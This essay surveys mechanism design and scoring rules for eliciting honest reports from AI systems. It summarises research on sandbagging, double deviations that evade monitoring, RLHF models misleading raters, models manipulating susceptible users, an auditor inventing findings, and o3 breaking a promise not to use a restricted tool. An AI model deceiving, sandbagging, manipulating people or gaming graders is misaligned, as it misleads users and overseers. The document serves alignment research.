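| Peer prediction with fixed forecasts | Agents share a common prior, and the designer knows it | Agents want only the score |
| Peer prediction with an expert model | Participants and experts share a common prior | Participants want only the score |
| Peer scores that outweigh private motives | The designer knows what each possible type believes about the others | The designer knows what each possible type wants |

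A common prior means that everyone starts from the same probabilities, so they disagree only if they have seen different evidence. All four schemes also assume that agents maximize their expected reward.

### Details that nobody knows

The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that mechanism design relied too heavily on common knowledge of this kind. The best scheme in a model often depends on exactly what probabilities each participant assigns to facts about the others. In practice nobody knows those probabilities, so Wilson urged theorists to look for rules that don't depend on them.

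In Miller and colleagues' product-review example, lying can score better than telling the truth if the system is wrong about how many products are high quality. The system forecasts a 71% chance that the next report will be good after a "good" report, and a 54% chance after a "bad" one. These forecasts are right only if half of all products are high quality. Suppose the buyers know that 80% are. A buyer who has a bad experience then thinks the next buyer has a 66% chance of a good one, which is closer to the forecast for "good". Under the logarithmic score, a false "good" report scores −0.65 on average, while an honest "bad" report scores −0.67. The truth remains the best report only if the real share of high-quality products is between about 29% and 74%.

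Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris turned Wilson's criticism into a precise requirement in their 2005 paper *Robust Mechanism Design*. They asked which outcomes a designer can achieve whatever the participants believe about each other. For a broad class of problems, they proved that achieving such outcomes requires truth-telling to be each participant's best choice whatever the others' types are, as long as the others are truthful. An auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid meets this requirement, because bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid. A proper scoring rule also meets it when the outcome is checked.

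When nobody can check the answers, peer prediction scores an agent's report against another agent's. It can't reward the truth without some assumption about what agents believe. Suppose an agent cares only about its score, and the other agent's report is fixed. If "good" then earns more than "bad", it does so whatever the agent saw. The truth can be the best report for both an agent that saw "good" and one that saw "bad" only if the two reports earn the same, which leaves no incentive to be truthful.

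### A large pool instead of a common prior

Qiu and colleagues call the common prior the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, and their Theorem 2 replaces it with a large and varied pool of models. The theorem assumes that the participants' and experts' priors are all drawn independently from the same population. A participant might profit from a lie tailored to one expert's unusual beliefs. Averaging many experts' forecasts makes such lies less profitable, because the average is close to the whole population's average.

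The theorem uses two limits. The first, I₀, limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's. The second, L₀, limits how much two agents can differ in the probability they give to the same answer. Both are logarithms of ratios, so a value of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7. Let |A| be the number of possible answers. If the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

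(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

then, with probability 1 − δ, no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying when everyone else is honest.

If I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a question with four possible answers needs about 1,500 participants and as many experts. If the answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula requires about 1.6 million of each. Even that is too low, because one long answer can change the probability of another by far more than a factor of 2.7. If I₀ + L₀ were 200, free text would need about 160 million of each.

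The true requirement may also be higher for short answers. The proof has a term with ε² where the theorem has ε, and ε² is usual for the inequality the proof relies on. With ε² throughout, the theorem would require about 18,000 participants and as many experts when there are four possible answers.

These numbers are enough to guarantee approximate honesty, but smaller pools might also work. Independence may be the harder condition to meet, since all copies of one model count as a single draw.

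The main experiments used three or four participants and usually one expert, so Theorem 2 doesn't usefully apply to them. Support for peer scores at that size has to come from Theorem 1, which relies on a common prior, or from the measured results. Those results are broadly consistent with Theorem 2. Scores distinguished honest from deceptive participants better when there were more participants, and groups of experts tended to do better than their best single member. Qiu and colleagues also found that peer scores tended to resist deception better in science and mathematics. They suggest that models' priors differ less in those subjects, but they did not test this.

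### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues study a single agent whose aims and abilities are both private. Their main assumption about ability is that an agent can hide it but not fake it, as when a strong programmer fails a test on purpose but a weak one can't pass by pretending to be strong. Formally, one type of agent can pose as another only if it can pass every evaluation that the other can pass. A "report" in this framework can be a test score or a statement, so deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, counts as a misreport.

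After reporting, the agent receives instructions, may learn more about its task, and then acts, so the scheme has to secure obedience as well as honesty. Checking each requirement separately is not enough. Suppose a developer monitors able agents closely and weak agents loosely, because weak agents can do little harm. An able agent's total payoff, including anything it privately gains, might be:

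| | Follows instructions | Takes a forbidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Shows its full ability | 3 | 1 |
| Pretends to be weak | 2 | 4 |

An agent loses if it only takes the shortcut or only pretends to be weak, but it gains a point if it does both, because it then takes the shortcut under loose monitoring. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation, and their revelation principle requires a scheme to deter it as well as each deviation alone.

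### When testing ability reveals bias

Their sandbagging example is about whether a developer can use tests of ability to control an agent with different aims. We can restate it in terms of spending. The right amount to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The agent learns the right amount but wants to spend a fixed sum more, called its bias. The developer can't observe the right amount and can only set a spending limit. The developer's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount.

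If the developer knows the bias, the best limit is $100 minus the bias, unless the agent can't manage that much. At that limit, overspending and underspending balance across the cases where the limit restrains the agent.

Suppose the developer faces one of two equally likely agents. Agent A can manage up to $90 and agent B up to $100. B can pose as A by failing a test, but A can't pose as B.

| | A's bias | B's bias | Best limits if the developer knows which agent it is | Best limits if the developer has to test |
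|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agent is less biased | $40 | $10 | A: $60, B: $90 | A: $60, B: $90 |
| Abler agent is more biased | $10 | $40 | A: $90, B: $60 | About $71 for both |

In the first case, B passes the harder test and gets a looser limit. A would like that limit too but can't pass the test, so testing works as well as knowing each agent's type. In the second case, the developer would like to give B the tighter limit, but B would then fail the test on purpose to get $90. The developer's best remaining option is to give both agents the same limit, which makes the test useless.

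Proposition 3 proves this for a continuous range of abilities. Testing works perfectly if bias falls as ability rises, and it adds nothing if bias rises with ability. If bias is highest at intermediate ability, the best scheme may give a range of agents the same limit, while the most able agents can still prove their ability and get a looser one.

The developer needs to know how bias varies with ability, but not which agent it is dealing with. For advanced AI systems, that relationship is in dispute. If every possible agent is equally able, tests of ability can't separate them, so a single limit for all of them is best. To set it, the developer needs to know only the average squared bias, provided that no possible bias is larger than the resulting limit.

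The designer's list of possible types can also be incomplete. In the peer-score scheme that outweighs private motives, a report outside the list brings an infinite penalty. To avoid this penalty, a trained model with aims that nobody thought to list would have to falsely report one of the listed types.

### A scheme that needs less information

Another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples comes closer to what Wilson asked for. A weak model monitors a strong one and can tell how biased the strong model is, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor is also biased, and the developer knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The developer offers the monitor a menu of reward schedules for the strong model, each of which cancels one specific bias.

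A biased monitor has an incentive to choose the wrong schedule to shift the strong model's actions toward what the monitor prefers. To prevent this, each schedule also rewards two extreme actions. The rewards are set so that a strong model whose bias matches the schedule has no reason to take either action, while one with any other bias sometimes does. The extreme actions are so bad for the monitor that it does best to choose the right schedule, and the strong model then does what the developer wants. If the action is how much to spend and the monitor's bias is at most $10, the upper extreme has to be more than $156.

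This scheme doesn't require the developer to know either model's bias. But it assumes that the monitor sees the strong model's bias exactly, and that both models respond precisely to their incentives. A strong model that misjudged its rewards could take one of the extreme actions by mistake.

An agent's type can also change over time, for example when a developer continues to train a model. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to cover this. The designer can then use future permissions to reward good behaviour now. But the best scheme depends on how strongly an agent's present type predicts its later types, so the designer must know that too.

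### Can an AI system have preferences?

The framework describes AI systems as having preferences, and Bergemann and colleagues defend this language in three ways. The literal defence is that training makes some actions more likely and others less likely, and a system's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. The metaphorical defence is that preferences are a compact description of stable choices and need not correspond to anything inside the system. Economists do much the same when they infer preferences from what people buy. The normative defence is that systems that compete in markets will be under pressure to choose coherently, because others can exploit an agent whose choices contradict each other.

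The metaphorical defence requires the least of a model, and some evidence supports it. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT models often passed economists' standard tests of consistent choice, and a 2025 study in which larger models chose more consistently between pairs of outcomes than smaller ones did.

They acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and say their results can be read as holding for a given prompt. This matters for screening because test prompts usually differ from those in ordinary use. A model could choose coherently in both settings but pursue different aims in each. Its behaviour in the test would then be a poor guide to its type in use, even if it never tried to hide anything.

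### People who know the scoring rule

Even if the designer knows an agent's beliefs and aims, a truthful scheme works only if the agent chooses the report with the highest expected reward. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson (2022) tested whether people do this using the binarized scoring rule, which rewards reports with chances of winning a prize. When the Brier score is paid in money, cautious people may move their reports towards 50% to avoid a large loss. The binarized rule removes that incentive because a truthful report gives the best overall chance of the prize, however someone feels about risk.

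In the experiment, a program picked a red or a blue urn, and students reported the probability that it was red. The researchers had already told them that probability, and so knew what a truthful report would be. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. In the instructions, the researchers told every group that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, and they also gave some groups numerical information about those chances.

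| Information about the chances of winning | Share of false reports |
|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| The chances for each urn | 41.5% |
| The chances for each urn, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |
| Feedback after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% |
| Feedback after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% |

The students who saw the numbers reported falsely almost twice as often as those who saw none. Their false reports tended to fall between the true probability and 50%. The calculator seemed to help, although its effect on the overall share of false reports was not statistically significant.

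If the chance of red is 80%, a truthful report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red but only 36% when it is blue. Falsely reporting 70% changes these figures to 91% and 51%, which could look attractive. It lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, an average loss of 8 cents. Some students said they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up.

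To check whether the incentives themselves were the problem, Danz and colleagues asked another group to choose among the pairs of chances without reporting a belief. Most still didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), the same economists reviewed other experiments and concluded that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

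### Language models under truthful schemes

Researchers have run similar tests on language models by describing a scheme in the prompt. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two open-weight models bid under a mechanism where the best bid is the bidder's true value. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equaled its true value in all 30 runs. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B's did so in only one, although its bids were on average less than one unit too low for an object worth 90. Both models still reached the efficient outcome every time. An early run made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was, because the researchers' program sometimes mistook step numbers in its reasoning for its bid.

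A model that bids truthfully may simply be stating its value when asked, so its bid doesn't prove that it is maximizing its payoff. A stronger test changes the incentives and checks whether the reports change too. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. To check a claim, a program changes the relevant part of the question several times, measures how often the answer changes, and uses the Brier score to compare the claim with that frequency.

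If there are too few checks to go round and the program checks only the parts that the model calls important, the model scores best by saying that nothing mattered, because it is then never checked and loses nothing. Even a truthful claim loses points on average when the program checks it, because a few trials give only a rough count. For a part that changes the answer half the time, a truthful model loses an average of 0.083 points when the program runs three trials. The truth is again the best report if the checks don't depend on the claims and every part has some chance of being checked.

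Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models a single choice between reports and told them the payoffs. When the checking rule changed, the models switched almost completely between telling the truth and claiming no influence. They came closer to maximizing their payoffs than the students did, but their task was easier because they did not have to work out the payoffs themselves.

Models also change their reports when no payoff is at stake. *Resist and Update* (2026) describes language models that misreport under pressure that gives them no new evidence. It presents a method that keeps a model's report close to the one it would give without the pressure, while still letting it respond to real evidence. A proper scoring rule does not protect against such pressure, because it makes the truth the best report only for an agent trying to maximize its score.

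## Do trained models learn what the reward pays for?

Zhang and colleagues told their models what score each report would receive. In ordinary training, a model gets no such description and can learn only from the scores of its own attempts. A reward can therefore favor a lie that the model never learns to tell, because it never tries that lie during training. A reward that makes honesty optimal can also produce a model that is honest only because it expects to be graded.

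### A lie has to occur before training can strengthen it

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner defended the view of reward as reinforcement and argued that a trained model need not want reward or even represent it. One of his examples, which Betley (2026) reuses in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, is an AI that picks up rubbish. It may learn a rule such as "when the rubbish detector fires near the centre of view, run the grabbing routine", which reliably earns reward without referring to it. Replies such as *The behavioral selection model* and *Physics of RL* accept this mechanism but count thinking about the reward as one of the computations that training can strengthen.

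On either view, training can strengthen a lie only if the policy sometimes tells it. If a policy tells a particular lie once in a million answers and training samples 100,000 answers, the chance that the lie appears even once is about 10%.

A lie that does appear spreads faster if it is already common. Suppose a policy chooses between one true and one false answer, and a single number sets the odds. Training that adjusts this number to raise the average reward as steeply as possible changes the probability p of the false answer at a rate proportional to

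gain × p²(1 − p)²,

where the gain is how much more the false answer earns. Starting at 1% instead of 10%, a lie with the same gain takes about eight times as long to reach 50%. A lie that starts at 10% and gains 0.1 points gets there sooner than one that starts at 1% and gains 0.5. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such rich-get-richer effects, in which the starting policy shapes what training reinforces.

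Some common methods also rescale the rewards within each group of attempts at a problem. If only two answers occur, training then reinforces the false one equally whether its reward is higher by 0.002 points or by 0.2. In practice, attempts differ in many other ways that affect the reward, and these differences can obscure a small gain.

What a model learns also depends on the slope of the reward near its current reports. The agent in Lovén and colleagues' setting believes its work has a 55% chance of success and earns a bonus of 0.04 for claiming at least 70%. Suppose its reports vary randomly around an average that starts at 55% and that training can adjust. If they typically vary by 2 percentage points, almost none reach 70%, so training leaves the average at 55%, although an average of about 73% would earn more. If they vary by 10 points, about 7% of them reach 70% at the start, and training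 raises the average to about 60%.

Learning can also make agents more honest. In 2022, Shi Feng, Fang-Yi Yu and Yiling Chen studied agents that learn from repeated peer prediction. They proved that agents converge on truthful reports if the scheme rewards agreement beyond chance and the agents adjust their strategies only according to the total reward each strategy has earned. They also showed that it isn't enough for each agent to do as well in the long run as it would have with the best fixed strategy. In the product-review example, honesty averages 0.08 points against an honest partner and −0.08 against one that swaps "good" and "bad". Honesty therefore earns a positive average score as long as the partner is honest more often than not, and learners who start out mostly honest tend to become more so.

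### Traits that spread without earning anything

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose a model is rewarded only for being right. Half of its attempts are right, and 60% of those sound confident, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If training removes the wrong attempts and changes nothing else, the share that sound confident rises from 50% to 60%.

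*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in a small simulation. Every run used the same reward, and only the trait's starting frequency and how closely it was associated with quality varied. The trait spread when the association was positive and declined when it was negative. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, closely matched the changes. In this setting, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and how much training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt. If no attempt shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't change.

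Training penalized admissions of failure in this way in the experiments by Feng, Goodman and colleagues, because models made them mostly in failed attempts.

### Did human feedback teach models to mislead?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for deception that developers had not tried to produce. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments on this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

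In the programming task, a program earned the full reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for the full set of tests. But a program that passed the two simplest tests and failed all the harder ones earned the same reward as a correct program.

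People then judged answers from before and after training without being told which were which. The 35 raters who judged answers about the stories had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run them. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

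| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The trained models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the raters' tests but failed other tests.

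Raters also became more confident in their wrong verdicts, but this finding is weaker because their bonus rewarded exaggeration. In the programming task, a rater who stated full confidence earned $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence the amounts were $4 and $2, and at 50% the rater got $2 either way. A rater with no idea would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty but get $2 by admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a proper scoring rule and warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. The bonus still gave raters a reason to pick the verdict they thought more likely, so this flaw affects the main results less.

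Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a more serious problem. During training on the stories, the program cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the reward could not distinguish a right guess from a wrong one with an equally good argument. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

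They then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but it stayed close to chance. Access to the full story therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

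The original study's lead author told Chandna and colleagues that the study deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

The human results still show that the trained models misled these raters more often, and that higher approval can hide a lack of progress. They don't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because here the policy had little chance of earning reward by being right. The repaired experiment shows that a reward learned from human preferences can increase accuracy when the policy can find the right answer. But Chandna and colleagues didn't test the task-specific reward model or repeat the human study, so the remaining wrong answers may also have become more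 convincing. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they didn't repeat the training.

The shopping assistant in Liang and colleagues' test is better evidence that a model can learn to mislead when it has the facts. It had the product data, but after preference training it more often claimed that products had features they lacked.

### Learning whom to mislead

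Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish between paid annotators, whose judgements most such training uses, and users who rate the answers they receive. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

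The models learned to exploit this evaluator-modelling gain even though it may have been tiny on average. Suppose manipulation raises a rating by 0.5 points with a susceptible user and lowers it by 0.5 with any other. Manipulating everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48 points, while manipulating only the susceptible 2% would raise it by 0.01. The gain is large in the few conversations where it occurs, and the model can identify those conversations from the user's messages. Filtering out bad answers with another model helped in some of the experiments, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

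AI graders can be misled too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. To keep false alarms rare, they also had to include models with nothing to find, so that an accusation would not always be right.

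### Does a model follow the grader or the developer?

None of these experiments shows whether the models were thinking about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that follows the developer behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers had to find a way to tell the two apart.

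They did this by training two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain feature and that developers or users prefer its opposite. The other copy read the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, gives the measure:

grader gap = (how often the feature appears when the grader prefers it) − (how often it appears when the grader prefers the opposite).

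If the documents only made the feature more familiar, it would become more common in both copies and the gap would stay near zero. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve a claim in a prompt or recognize it as a test.

Researchers applied the method to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

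| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A developer who tested only the copies that expected a grader to reward honesty would conclude that the late model was more honest, even though its honesty depended on that expectation.

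Averaged over 14 evaluations, the gap also tended to grow during training on harmless matters of programming style. Gaps between users, developers and a fictional EU law changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. They also trained three versions to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the measure correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

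A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, since a model that sides with users because it thinks a grader is looking for that will appear not to be a reward-seeker. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 concluded that the conflict between grader and user was a test and wrote what the user wanted.

The effect may also be specific to some training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked tasks.

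Variety in the training tasks may be one reason for such differences. Suppose training makes 100 updates, and each update that rewards a habit multiplies its strength by 1.1. With a single task, a trick for that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards both become about 13,800 times stronger. With ten tasks, each trick gets only ten updates and becomes 2.6 times stronger, while the general habit still gets all 100. Even if the general habit starts a thousand times weaker than each trick, it ends up about five times stronger.

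*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) develop a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

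### Honest answers to questions that nobody can check

Developers could keep the reward from conflicting with the truth by rewarding only correct answers to questions they can check, but they would still want honest answers to the questions they can't. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described getting those answers as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. Friedl and colleagues state the problem using causal influence diagrams and prove two results about it.

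In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns to predict correctness. An honest agent gives its own best guess, while an evaluation simulator gives the label it expects from the engineer. They call an agent robustly capable on a set of situations if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.

The first result is their theorem that if the engineer makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the engineer's most likely label differs from the label most likely to be true. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that is optimal across a wide enough range of situations must have an accurate model of the world. It therefore believes the true label while giving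 the false one.

How much this matters in practice depends on how close training comes to the optimum. If 1% of the code contains a kind of bug that the engineer always misses, an honest agent that recognizes the bug scores 99% and a simulator scores 100%. Training that stops at 99% may leave the honest agent in place. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, so it doesn't cover an agent that can edit the log the engineer reads.

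Now suppose the engineer's training labels are all correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent with enough information and ability gives correct answers exactly when it is honest, so an honest agent gets the highest possible reward. But the simulator gets the same reward: if the training set has 1,000 pieces of code, both agents score 1,000. After training, someone asks about 100 pieces with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The simulator approves all 100, as the engineer would have, while the honest agent reports the faults it finds.

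The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. They favour the same policies in every training situation because the evaluator makes no mistakes in those situations. They favour different policies in at least one situation outside training, where the evaluator does make mistakes. An agent that has learned to match the evaluator is therefore fully capable in training but dishonest when the evaluator is wrong. If training doesn't favour one agent over another when both are equally capable in the training situations, it may produce the dishonest one. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because an agent with either goal would get them all right.

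### Is training indifferent between the two?

This second theorem depends mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent between the agents with the highest reward. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. So if one of the agents with the highest reward is dishonest, training may produce a dishonest agent, though the theorem doesn't give a probability. Because the definition depends on what developers know, learning more about training could make the assumption false even if training itself doesn't change.

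Reward alone can't favour one of two policies that always score the same. As a rough model, suppose an honest policy starts out nine times as likely as an evaluation simulator, and each question on which the simulator scores higher raises its relative odds by 5%. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, the odds stay at nine to one. If it makes learnable mistakes on 1% of questions, the simulator becomes as likely as the honest policy after about 46 mistakes, or 4,600 questions. In this model, perfect feedback helps by preserving any advantage the honest policy starts with.

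What a model learns in real training also depends on where the policy starts, how easily it learns each habit and how strongly developers penalize complicated solutions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalizing complexity and slow computation, but described cases in which the simulator would be simpler or faster than the honest agent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible as reward-seeking itself, so there may be more than one alternative to honesty that looks the same in training.

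Experiments suggest that training does have tendencies, but not all in the same direction. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits improved behaviour beyond the areas it covered, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. Such a tendency would favour honesty on questions the reward doesn't check. The late version of o3 tended towards satisfying the grader instead, but its training had no safety component and its graders were presumably imperfect, so it doesn't show what happens with perfect feedback.

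The impossibility result covers only training that depends on an agent's behaviour, so a developer could still try looking inside the model. Wen and colleagues did this with a detector that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models. When asked about stories they had barely seen, those models probably didn't know that their answers were wrong, in which case there may have been no hidden belief to detect.
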